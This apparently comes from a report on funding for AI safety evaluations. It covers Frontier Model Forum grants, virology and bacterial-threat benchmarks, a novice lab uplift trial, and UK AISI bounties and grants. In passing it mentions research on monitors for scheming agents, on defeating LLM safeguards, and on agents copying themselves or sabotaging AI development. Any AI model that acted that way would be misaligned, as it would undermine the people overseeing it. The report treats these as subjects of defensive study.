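Reviewers scored proposals on criteria including impact, feasibility, the team's record and plans for handling dangerous findings. The fund expected applicants to release their work openly unless they could justify restrictions. People without a record in AI safety could compete if their project was well defined, preferably with expert advisers.

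In December 2025, more than ten months after the last deadline, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. Roughly one in ten applicants received a grant.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by AI agents without access to their internal workings |
| California Institute of Technology | An AI system for detecting certain biological threats |
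| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of several agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | The gap between LLM safety measures and the people trying to defeat them |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
| Morgan State University | Performance of people in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and human uplift study on ICS, probably industrial control systems |
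| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions affect groups of interacting LLMs |

The Forum did not publish the amount of each grant, so outsiders cannot compare its spending on, for example, benchmarks and monitoring tools. Four of the 11 recipients had already received money from the fund or from Open Philanthropy. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had built the fund's two earlier biology tests, and FutureHouse and the University of Illinois had received Open Philanthropy grants. There may have been few strong applicants, but the overlap also means that several funders relied on the same small group of test builders.

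The delay probably hurt the projects too, because applicants had planned around the models of January 2025 and the Forum announced the awards most of a year later.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can give useful practical advice when a laboratory experiment on viruses goes wrong. According to the Forum, it has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions.

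A model can do well on a general biology exam by remembering textbooks, but questions about failed experiments depend more on tacit knowledge. The original images also make contamination less likely, because a model could not have seen them in published papers during training. SecureBio left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test covers skills with both legitimate and harmful uses without serving as a weapons manual.

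In the April 2025 paper that introduced the test, Jasper Götting and colleagues reported that virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. With 322 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about five percentage points, so luck in the choice of questions could not explain the gap.

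The experts' average of 22% may mean that the questions are very difficult and specialized, or that experts disagree with the official answers. Expert review makes the second explanation less likely, and wrong answers in the key would have lowered the models' scores too. Although o3 was about twice as likely as the experts to answer this kind of question correctly, this does not mean it was twice as good a virologist. In a real laboratory, the experts would have had many other advantages, including being able to look at the whole experiment.

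The test remained in use in late 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a model called Beam among the best performers on the questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The report lists 107 such questions out of 279 in the complete test. SecureBio may have revised the set after the Forum counted 322, in which case older and newer scores are not exactly comparable. According to the report, the text-only score does not represent performance on the whole test, and the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

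The second caution is more important. Like the imaginary exam on failed experiments above, the Virology Capabilities Test is better at ruling a risk out than at ruling it in. It cannot show whether a beginner could ask a model the right questions, recognize a wrong answer, and do the work by hand.

### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights approached the problem from the attacker's side. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks for asking many unconnected questions. Its main example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model could get 75% of such questions wrong, but the 25% it gets right might together provide fairly complete guidance for one dangerous task, in which case its low score would understate the risk.

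They had two other objections. Earlier tests seemed to focus on sophisticated attackers, although people with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. The tests also focused on biology, while an attacker would need help with planning and other practical, non-scientific matters.

The framework has five levels, from broad to specific: categories of activity, smaller components, tasks, the questions a person might have about each task, and the exact prompts that testers give to a model. Because each prompt belongs to a task, testers can see which steps toward an attack a model would help with most, not just an average. The aim was to keep prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer, since a model that only repeats information available online gives an attacker little uplift. Finding that information much faster would also be uplift.

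The finished benchmark has about 1,000 prompts and covers only bacterial threats, which the team chose as a pilot. In June 2025 the Forum was holding back the dataset and the related papers until reviewers had checked them for information that could help an attacker. By December the team had published several papers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) covers putting the dataset to use.

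The builders acknowledged a weakness that affects every benchmark of this kind. As far as they knew, nobody who writes such tests has planned a biological attack, so test writers have to reason from past cases and may miss a method that a determined attacker would find. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) considers the framework an important step toward realistic scenarios but criticizes it for still working task by task, without an explicit scale for the severity of harmful responses or a way to follow misuse from start to finish. The structure improves on a set of unconnected questions, but the benchmark still evaluates only a model's answers and doesn't measure what people manage to do with them.

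### The novice laboratory trial

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded a direct test of this last question. They announced the trial in June 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The paper lists both funders, along with the Packard Foundation, and its design matches the announcement. Luca Righetti, who had argued that existing tests could rule risks out but not in, was one of its two senior authors.

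The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and LLMs, and 76 to use the internet only. The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

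Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or showed them how to use the equipment. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

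The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone in either group completed all three.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62, P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
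| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated afterward from all five | | | Ratio 1.42, 95% credible interval 0.74–2.62 |

The trial therefore found no significant benefit on its main outcome, but it was too small to reliably detect a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish (about 14 and 31 people). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

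Hong and colleagues addressed this problem with a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They did this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison. The model estimated that LLM access multiplied the chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that access lowered the chance of success, to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

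The estimated ratio for the three core tasks together was 1.32. At that ratio, if 6.6% of people could finish without an LLM, about 8.7% could finish with one, or one or two more people in a group of 77. That increase would be small in a classroom, but for a danger on the scale of a pandemic, the result depends heavily on how many people try, which the trial was not designed to estimate.

The LLM group had a clearer advantage in partial progress. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

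The participants' behavior helps explain why models that beat virologists on a written test gave beginners so little help. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test require one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by copying than by reading. The LLM group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

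The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, since a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, but harder in others, since participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks. The models date from the summer of 2025, and the researchers warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. People with more practice, or with newer models and software built for laboratory work, might do considerably better.

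The companies had an interest in the result and were fairly closely involved in the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, was a member. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the study's design and operations. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. To protect the analysis in ways that outsiders can verify, the researchers registered the main outcome before participants started, registered the statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and published their code.

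## The UK AI Security Institute's bounties, grants and contracts

The UK AI Security Institute did not sell models, so it did not have the conflict of interest that the Forum and Anthropic had to manage. It also had its own testers. In a review of its first year, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model, in-depth examinations by threat experts, and uplift studies with participants such as novices or computer science students. With these resources, it could have spent its whole budget on its own staff.

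The AI Security Institute paid outsiders partly because it could not do all the work itself. In its published approach to evaluations, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that it could not test every released model. It began with risks where it had the expertise or could find a partner that did. It also wanted to create suppliers. A Contracts Finder (2025) notice describes hiring several partners to develop evaluations as a way to stimulate the market for safety research, and the institute lists support for the wider research community as one of its three main areas of effort. This second purpose makes the spending harder to judge, because a grant could help a good research group get started even if the institute never used the group's results.

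The institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, paid £164,700 for four weeks of work on cyber evaluations in July and August 2023, according to a Contracts Finder (2023) notice. Contracts suit work that the buyer can specify in advance, while bounties and grants let the institute pay for ideas it had not thought of. Grants also pay for research that makes satisfactory progress, even if the result is disappointing, whereas people who build evaluations for a bounty bear that risk themselves.

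### The bounty for agent tasks

The bounty opened on 5 November 2024 for evaluations of autonomous systems, meaning agents that can work for long periods without supervision. The AI Safety Institute gave the example of a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, where people might lose control of it. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, the page for a one-day event in London that supported the bounty, lists two other areas of interest, the acquisition of dangerous resources and "development and assurance compromise." The second presumably means sabotage of how people build and check AI systems.

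The institute also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds, since weak scaffolding could have made a dangerous model look harmless.

In the first stage, applicants submitted only a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. Interest was higher than the institute had expected, so it extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December. Successful applicants then received feedback as they built the evaluation or scaffold, which was due by 15 March 2025. Those building an evaluation received the £2,000 for computing at this stage, and the main payment only after the institute accepted the finished work.

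At the advertised rate of £100 to £200 per hour, a task that took 60 hours to develop would earn between £6,000 and £12,000. This would be good pay, but builders would receive it only if their task was accepted. Someone who could earn £60 an hour elsewhere would give up £3,600 to build the task, so they would need a 60% chance of acceptance to break even at the lower rate and a 30% chance at the higher rate. Funding for computing would not change this much, since it covered an expense. The institute reduced the risk by rejecting weak designs before anyone built them and by promising to tell builders as early as it could how likely they were to be paid. It also offered to match applicants who had similar ideas and to pay more for exceptional tasks.

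*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, describes the evaluations the institute would accept. Every evaluation had to run in Inspect, the institute's own software, and be scored without human graders. Builders had to show that a person or a leading model could complete at least one sample, so that a score of zero would not simply mean the task was broken. They also had to include a canary string, a unique code that lets people check later whether the files ended up in a model's training data.

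Other features were optional. The institute wanted a pass-or-fail main score, with extra measures of partial progress, and advised builders to divide long tasks into subtasks. Ideally, the best models would not master a task for another 12 to 24 months. Black and colleagues also recommended asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make a job much easier than it looks. They discouraged using a model to grade answers numerically, a method with known biases.

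These rules are much stricter than those of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, which accepted human graders and results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The institute was strict because it would have to run and maintain the tasks itself on successive new models, and a task that needed its author present would have been nearly useless. But requiring automation excludes tasks whose success is a matter of judgment, such as persuading someone over several weeks.

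A second rule barred evaluations from encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, so builders had to simulate the dangerous parts or test harmless steps that lead up to them. The rule is necessary, but it makes evaluations less realistic and so weakens their construct validity. For example, an agent that rents a server from a simulated company has not shown that it could get past a real company's identity and payment checks.

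### What became of the bounty

There is little public evidence of what the bounty produced. Arcadia Impact wanted each team at its event to submit a design to the institute, and 49 people signed up for the 60 places. The organizers offered £3,400 in prizes, but their judges had no say in whether the institute would pay for a design.

The institute added approved evaluations to a private repository and took over their maintenance. It does not appear to have published how many designs it received, how many tasks it accepted, how much it paid or which models it later tested on those tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bounty produced good tests cheaply or mostly helped the institute meet people who might build them.

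The AI Security Institute has good reasons to keep the tasks private, since publishing them would risk contamination and the institute has said that its test results often contain sensitive material. Neither reason applies to the number of accepted tasks or the total paid, which would not be useful to a developer. Eight days after launching the bounty, the institute announced Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of dozens of evaluations. Outsiders can examine that collection more easily than anything the bounty added to the private one.

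### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The institute's first grant program moved it away from testing models. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the program at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, she argued that evaluation systems for AI models were now in place, so the next phase of her plan had to be about making AI safe across society. This was an optimistic view of evaluation, since less than six months later the institute was advertising for outsiders to broaden its tests.

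The new Labour government opened the grants in October 2024, with £4 million for about 20 projects in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguishes systemic safety from model safety. Model safety means making the models themselves safer, for instance by evaluating their harmful capabilities. Systemic safety means protecting the society that uses them, with a focus on problems likely to arise within two to five years. For example, a systemic project might limit the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them rather than the models that generate them.

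Each project leader had to be employed by an eligible UK organization, though up to 30% of the funding could go to partners abroad. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, handled the applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 proposals to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Fewer than one in 15 applicants received a grant.

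The 20 grants were worth up to £200,000 each. Judging by the titles, three of the projects directly test AI systems:

- Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are working on evaluations and certification for agents that interact with a computer's operating system.
- Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating how well groups of AI agents cooperate.
- Researchers from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology are assessing the privacy risk from models that can work out where a photograph was taken.

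Two more projects study how agents behave and probably involve some testing. The one at Edinburgh covers competitive and cooperative games, and the one at Leeds covers cooperation between agents in telecommunications.

The remaining 15 do not appear to evaluate models. Two concern work: one at Queen Mary University of London on workplace risks from AI, and one on training people who work alongside machines at sea and in robotics. Six each deal with a particular sector or use: hospitals, courts, investment, hazardous industries, wearable devices and synthetic data for self-driving vehicles. The Alan Turing Institute is studying AI-generated disinformation during security incidents, Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI accidents, and Imperial College is building technology to keep data confidential while a model processes it. A philosophical project at Oxford is about how AI should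 handle hard choices. The last three concern the reliability of information, accountability, and responsible AI in the public sector.

The five projects whose titles suggest testing would account for £1 million of the £4 million if each received the maximum. Titles are an imperfect guide, since a project on AI in hospitals may well include checks on a model's answers. But those checks would cover a particular use, and the institute designed the program to complement its model testing.

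AISI's main measures of success for the first phase were whether it identified subjects for larger grants and gave researchers a common understanding of the field. AISI planned to award the larger grants in a second phase. In mid-2025 it said the 20 projects were under way and applications had closed, but it did not mention a second phase. It does not appear to have awarded the other £4.5 million since.

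### The Challenge Fund

The institute launched the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Evaluation was again among the purposes of its funding, which was for "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations" (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*, 2025). The UK government said the fund would help prevent misuse of AI, protect critical systems and keep humans in control, and argued that this would make the public more willing to use the technology. Researchers at universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, and the institute gave priority to work that would not happen without its support.

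Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for at least 25 projects. The institute originally planned to pay at the end of a project, after it had approved a final report, though it would consider earlier partial payments. These terms would have been hard on small organizations. A nonprofit with a £200,000 grant might have had to cover several months of salaries from its reserves. The institute later changed to monthly payments in arrears, which are much easier to manage but still difficult for a group with no savings.

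The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the original terms allowed up to 12 weeks to shortlist an application and another 12 to decide on the full proposal. The institute later allowed two to four weeks for shortlisting and four weeks for the decision. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

The institute does not appear to have published a list of Challenge Fund recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided the £5 million between tests and safeguards. Applicants knew that their research might feed into the institute's own model testing, but without names, outsiders cannot trace which projects were used. The institute was less open than it had been with the systemic grants, for which it published all 20 recipients, including their leaders and titles.

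### Evaluation as a service

The institute also bought evaluation work through government procurement. According to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), it signed a £5 million contract on 1 July 2025 with Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit, for research and evaluations to inform decisions about AI security risks and how to reduce them. The institute had initially estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million.

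Eighteen organizations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The institute gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. If it awarded the price marks in proportion to the cheapest bid, which is a common method, a bid costing twice as much would lose 10 marks but could make them up by scoring 15 percentage points higher on quality.

At the bounty's top rate, £5 million would pay for more than 400 tasks of 60 hours each. That comparison overstates the bounty's relative value, because the contract covers research as well as tests and gives the institute continuing access to a supplier's staff. If a new model solves a test, the supplier can build a harder one, whereas bounty winners had no obligations after delivery. However, the contract makes the institute dependent on one organization's staff and ideas, while the bounty had drawn in people the institute had never heard of.

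The grant rules also push some work toward contracts. The government treats its grants as support for noncommercial research, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that an organization that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain government grants over three years. A company whose main business is testing models would reach this limit quickly, but it can still sell its services under a contract.

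### Who owns the work and who may publish it

Grants and contracts differ most in what happens to the finished work. Recipients of the systemic grants own what they create, but must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and must release any software under an open-source license. These terms suit most research but are awkward for benchmarks, because developers can train on a published test. If the Oxford team builds a test of operating-system agents, it will have to publish the software unless it gets written agreement to do otherwise.

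The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), used different terms for its grants under the Alignment Project, the institute's later fund for alignment research. Under DSIT's standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, the recipient again owns the work, but the government receives a permanent, free, worldwide license to use it in support of other projects. The license lets the government publish the work, sell it or pass it to others, so a researcher could not stop the government from giving a funded tool to another country's safety institute.

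The agreement is less clear about what researchers may publish. Its definition of confidential information includes information that either side develops during the funded work. Read literally, that could cover the results, but the institute accepts research papers as final deliverables, so it presumably expects publication.

The department can also stop the grant or reclaim the money if a recipient makes poor progress or brings the department into disrepute. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. There is no sign that the institute has used the disrepute clause against a critic. Even so, a researcher whose findings reflect badly on government policy might prefer the terms of the AI Safety Fund, which promised applicants that criticism of its funders would not count against them.

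Under a contract, the buyer and the supplier agree on who owns the work and whether it can be published. Under British copyright law, the supplier keeps the copyright in commissioned software unless the contract transfers it, but a buyer that wants private tests has good reason to insist on a transfer or on secrecy. The published notice for the £5 million contract covers the price, the bidders and the marking scheme but neither ownership nor publication. The institute will probably decide whether to publish any finding by Rethink Priorities that a model has a dangerous skill.

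| Instrument | Who proposes the work | Who owns it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | The builder, within the institute's areas of interest | The institute buys or licenses scaffolds | Accepted evaluations go into a private repository |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | The researcher | The researcher | The public, with software released as open source |
| Government grants in the Alignment Project | The researcher, with advice from the institute | The researcher, with a broad license for the government | Research papers are an accepted result, and the government may publish the work too |
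| £5 million contract | The institute | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The choice of instrument therefore largely settles whether a test stays secret or open to outside checks.

### From measuring risk to reducing it

The institute launched its largest outside fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the fund's aim as developing mitigations, meaning ways to reduce risks from AI systems that act against people's intentions. Researchers could propose ways to stop a system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it was trying to, or ways to design systems that would not try. The fund does not pay for capability tests. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million for projects normally lasting four to six months. The maximum was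 five times the limit of the two earlier programs.

The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and paired each with a staff member to help improve the proposal. On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, the government announced the first 60 grants. The recipients came from eight countries, according to GovConExec, a government contracting news site.

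Three of the 60 projects show how far the subject of the funding had moved from evaluation. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can follow. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. These projects would need evaluations to show that they worked, but their purpose is not to build those evaluations.

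The coalition had £27 million by February 2026. The first phase of the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and the Rethink Priorities contract totalled £14 million, and only part of that paid for evaluation. Comparing these totals exaggerates the government's own change of direction, because partners supplied some of the £27 million and the institute continued to test models with its own staff. The comparison does show which work the institute could raise outside money for. A method for making AI systems obey instructions is useful to every developer, whereas a harder test of dangerous capabilities may only burden a developer.

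The growth did not continue. In February the government expected a second round that summer. By August 2026, however, AISI had closed applications and thought a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. By then it described the £27 million as already awarded, which would mean the first round used all of it.

### Company money in a government fund

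OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million the coalition had added since its launch. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined at the start, and Microsoft joined along with OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, the parent company of Amazon Web Services, were also members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The coalition funds alignment research rather than companies' tests of their own models, where company funding would pose the clearest danger. A new method of training AI systems can succeed or fail in public regardless of who paid for it. Without the companies, the institute would also have funded fewer projects. Amazon's contribution included computing that many university groups could not otherwise afford.

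The companies may still influence which research gets done. The application guidance lets each funder review and score proposals by its own criteria, and partners can use grant agreements with different terms from the government's. The institute considered conflicts of interest and kept staff who had helped applicants off the panel that assessed full proposals. This protects against staff favoring applicants they had helped, but it does not stop a company from funding the research most useful to its own products. Some private members also offered to invest in commercial alignment work, so they could profit from what they funded.

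This relationship is more delicate because the institute also tests the models of companies that now help pay for its grants. It depends on those companies for access before a release, as Anthropic's refusal over Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. An official who wants both early access and a contribution to the next fund has two reasons to avoid offending a developer. There is no evidence that the money has changed a test result. However, OpenAI could easily withdraw its £5.6 million, which is a trivial sum for the company but more than the institute's entire Challenge Fund.

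Better disclosure would make the arrangement easier to judge. When the institute announced the first grants, it gave a figure for OpenAI but not for the other companies, and it did not say whose money paid for the three projects it described.

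## New benchmarks or better methods: what the money bought

Evaluation funding can pay for new benchmarks or for research on evaluation methods, which may not produce any new test tasks. Methods research covers how evaluators should sample a model's answers, score them, bring out the model's best performance and interpret the results, including how well a score predicts real-world harm. Without this research, a benchmark can mislead even if all its tasks are good.

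### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose two agents take a hacking benchmark of 40 tasks. Agent A has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Agent B always solves the same 12 tasks and never the other 28. With one attempt per task, A scores about 10% on average and B scores 30%, so B looks much more dangerous.

Now suppose the evaluators allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, a rule known as pass@10. If A's attempts are independent, its chance of solving each task becomes

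1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and A scores about 65%. B still scores 30%, because further attempts never help it. A overtakes B as soon as the evaluators allow four attempts.

A stricter rule, usually called best-of-ten, also allows ten attempts, but the agent or an automated judge must pick one to submit without knowing which is correct. A still scores 65% if the judge always recognizes a correct attempt, but drops back to 10% if the judge picks at random.

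None of these scores is wrong. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can try ten times without risk, and pass@10 describes that situation fairly well. An attacker inside a company's live network may set off an alarm with the first failure, so the single-attempt score is more relevant. With 4,000 tasks of the same kind, evaluators could measure both scores very precisely, but they would still have to decide which one bears on the danger they are worried about. If one team tested A with ten attempts and another tested B with one, a reader who saw only the two percentages would probably draw the wrong conclusion about what changed.

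### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy, the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI have named a recipient and a subject for at least 62 awards that paid for evaluation or came from programs that covered it. Open Philanthropy made 28 of them, the Forum 14 and UK AISI 20. The table below counts each award once, under the main thing the funder said the recipient would deliver, regardless of what the project later produced. A set of tasks counts as a benchmark, even if its builders had to invent a scoring method. Software that helps people run tests or view results counts as a tool, and work that lets outsiders examine a model counts as access.

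| Main output | Awards | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 26 | About $23.4 million for 21 awards |
| Uplift study | 2 | None |
| Method research | 2 | $2.6 million |
| Tool | 2 | $18,548 for one award |
| Access for outside evaluators | 3 | $17.6 million |
| Unclear | 8 | $10 million for one award, up to £200,000 each for five |
| Not evaluation | 19 | Up to £200,000 each for 15 |

Benchmarks make up 26 of the 35 awards that fit one of the five types. Their share of the money is smaller, because access received $17.6 million, nearly all of it in two grants to OpenMined. Method research received about a ninth as much as benchmarks because it got only two awards. Those two averaged $1.3 million, slightly more than the average benchmark award.

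One of the two grants funded Tatsunori Hashimoto's project at Stanford on measurements that are less sensitive to style and scale. The other, according to Good Ventures, gave Daniel Kang $680,000 over two years to develop a better theoretical and empirical understanding of capability benchmarks. It came through Open Philanthropy's AI governance call rather than its evaluation call. Both researchers had also received benchmark money under the 2023 call, and Kang also led the research on zero-knowledge proofs for audits. Kang therefore appears under three of the five types, which suggests how few people do this work.

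Several awards could reasonably go elsewhere in the table:

- Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists Hashimoto's earlier $880,000 award as a benchmark, but Open Philanthropy described the work as a large-scale experiment on whether agents can produce research ideas. It counts here as a benchmark because the call that paid for it accepted nothing else.
- Nemesys Insights promised the AI Safety Fund both a benchmark and an uplift study. It counts as a benchmark.
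- The fund's grants to FAR.AI, on the gap between safety measures and the people trying to defeat them, and to the University of Illinois, on agents that operate a computer, could produce tests, methods or neither. Both count as unclear.
- Five of UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants involve testing, judging by their titles, but a title does not show whether the project will produce tasks or a method. They also count as unclear.

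The most important unclear case is RAND's $10 million for Canary, because Longterm Wiki doesn't separate the budget for method research from the budget for testing. If all of it went to methods, method research would have received more than half as much as benchmarks instead of a ninth. Canary had already attracted more money from outside these programs. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, of which about $17 million would support METR's work. The $38 million is more than Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call, and it pays for staff who both develop methods and run tests.

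Gaps in the public record could also change this comparison. The table omits Anthropic's grants and UK AISI's Challenge Fund projects and bounty tasks, none of which are published. It also omits UK AISI's contracts, because they bought staff time and advice along with tests. The Challenge Fund alone could have paid for 25 projects. If all of them were method research, which is very unlikely, methods would narrowly outnumber benchmarks. In the other direction, the 2023 call paid out between $5 million and $6 million that public grant pages do not account for, and under its rules all of that money went to benchmarks.

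The funders also paid for studies of how people use LLMs, which could help people understand test scores. Under the companion call of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $266,805 for a project led by Hong Shen and Fei Fang to build a database and taxonomy of the ways people use LLMs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use*, Open Philanthropy also gave Rethink Priorities $115,887 for surveys and interviews about how various groups use these models. Knowing what people do with models would help evaluators choose realistic tasks and conditions.

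### The proposals Open Philanthropy was missing

The funders' rules explain much of the imbalance. The 2023 call accepted only benchmarks and produced 18 of the 26 benchmark awards, counting Kang's later supplement. Without those 18, the table would have eight benchmark awards and nine awards for uplift studies, methods, tools and access combined.

In 2025, applicants could choose between benchmarks, evaluation science and access, so rules can't explain what they proposed. A week before the deadline, *Evals projects I'd like to see* reported many strong proposals for benchmarks related to catastrophic risks, but still saw "low-hanging fruit" in access and security and in the science of evaluations. The post gave one staff member's personal view, was meant to attract applications, and included no numbers. It is still the best available evidence of what researchers offered, since funders rarely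 describe the proposals they receive.

Some projects in the post did not require a new benchmark. One was a standard for reporting test conditions, including the effort spent on prompts, the tools available, the time and computing budgets, and whether the score came from pass@k or best-of-k. Another was a comparison of tests run by developers, governments and trusted third parties, with an analysis of how each arrangement might fail.

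A third was better statistics for agent benchmarks. If evaluators run Agent B ten times on each of the 40 hacking tasks and treat the 400 results as independent, the margin of error on its 30% score is about 4.5 percentage points. But B does the same thing every time, so repeating a task adds no information about how it would do on others. The margin based on 40 tasks is about 14 points. Repeated attempts are much more informative for Agent A, whose success is mostly luck. Most real agents fall between the two, and evaluators need a method to work out where.

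Researchers preferred to propose benchmarks, and there are several plausible reasons why. A benchmark is easier to specify, because the applicant can promise a certain number of tasks and results from a few models. It is also easier to finish, because a team that has written its tasks and run its baselines has something to deliver however the models score. By contrast, one of the method questions in the 2025 call was how to be confident that a high score justifies action, which no researcher could promise to settle in two years. Journals and conferences can publish a benchmark with a ranking of well-known models, and a grantmaker can check that it exists. The $25 million spent through the 2023 call had also shown researchers what kind of work this funder preferred.

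Access projects have the added obstacle of needing partners. OpenMined's software, PySyft, is meant to allow double-blind evaluations, in which the developer cannot see the test and the tester cannot see the model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and UK AISI tried this across their own systems in 2024, with the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset. The trial gave useful feedback on security and ease of use, but it could not show that either side would trust the software with secrets, because neither had any to protect. OpenMined later reported an evaluation of a proprietary model. A university group could not have arranged that evaluation by itself, though it could write a hundred hacking tasks without any company's help.

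Difficulty is only part of the explanation if the staff member was right that easy opportunities remained. A reporting standard does not require a breakthrough or a developer's permission, but it probably attracts fewer applicants than a new benchmark because it brings less recognition. Open Philanthropy seems to have compensated for this when it chose the winners. Hashimoto's method project received 36% of the $5.3 million that Good Ventures attributes to the call, though two grants are too few to infer a policy from.

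### Which should come first

In Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, Ajeya Cotra argued for starting with benchmarks. At the time, almost none measured the extreme capabilities that experts disagreed about. She cited preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic benchmarks can change people's minds. Better statistics for MMLU would not have changed these experts' minds, since they already agreed about how its scores would rise.

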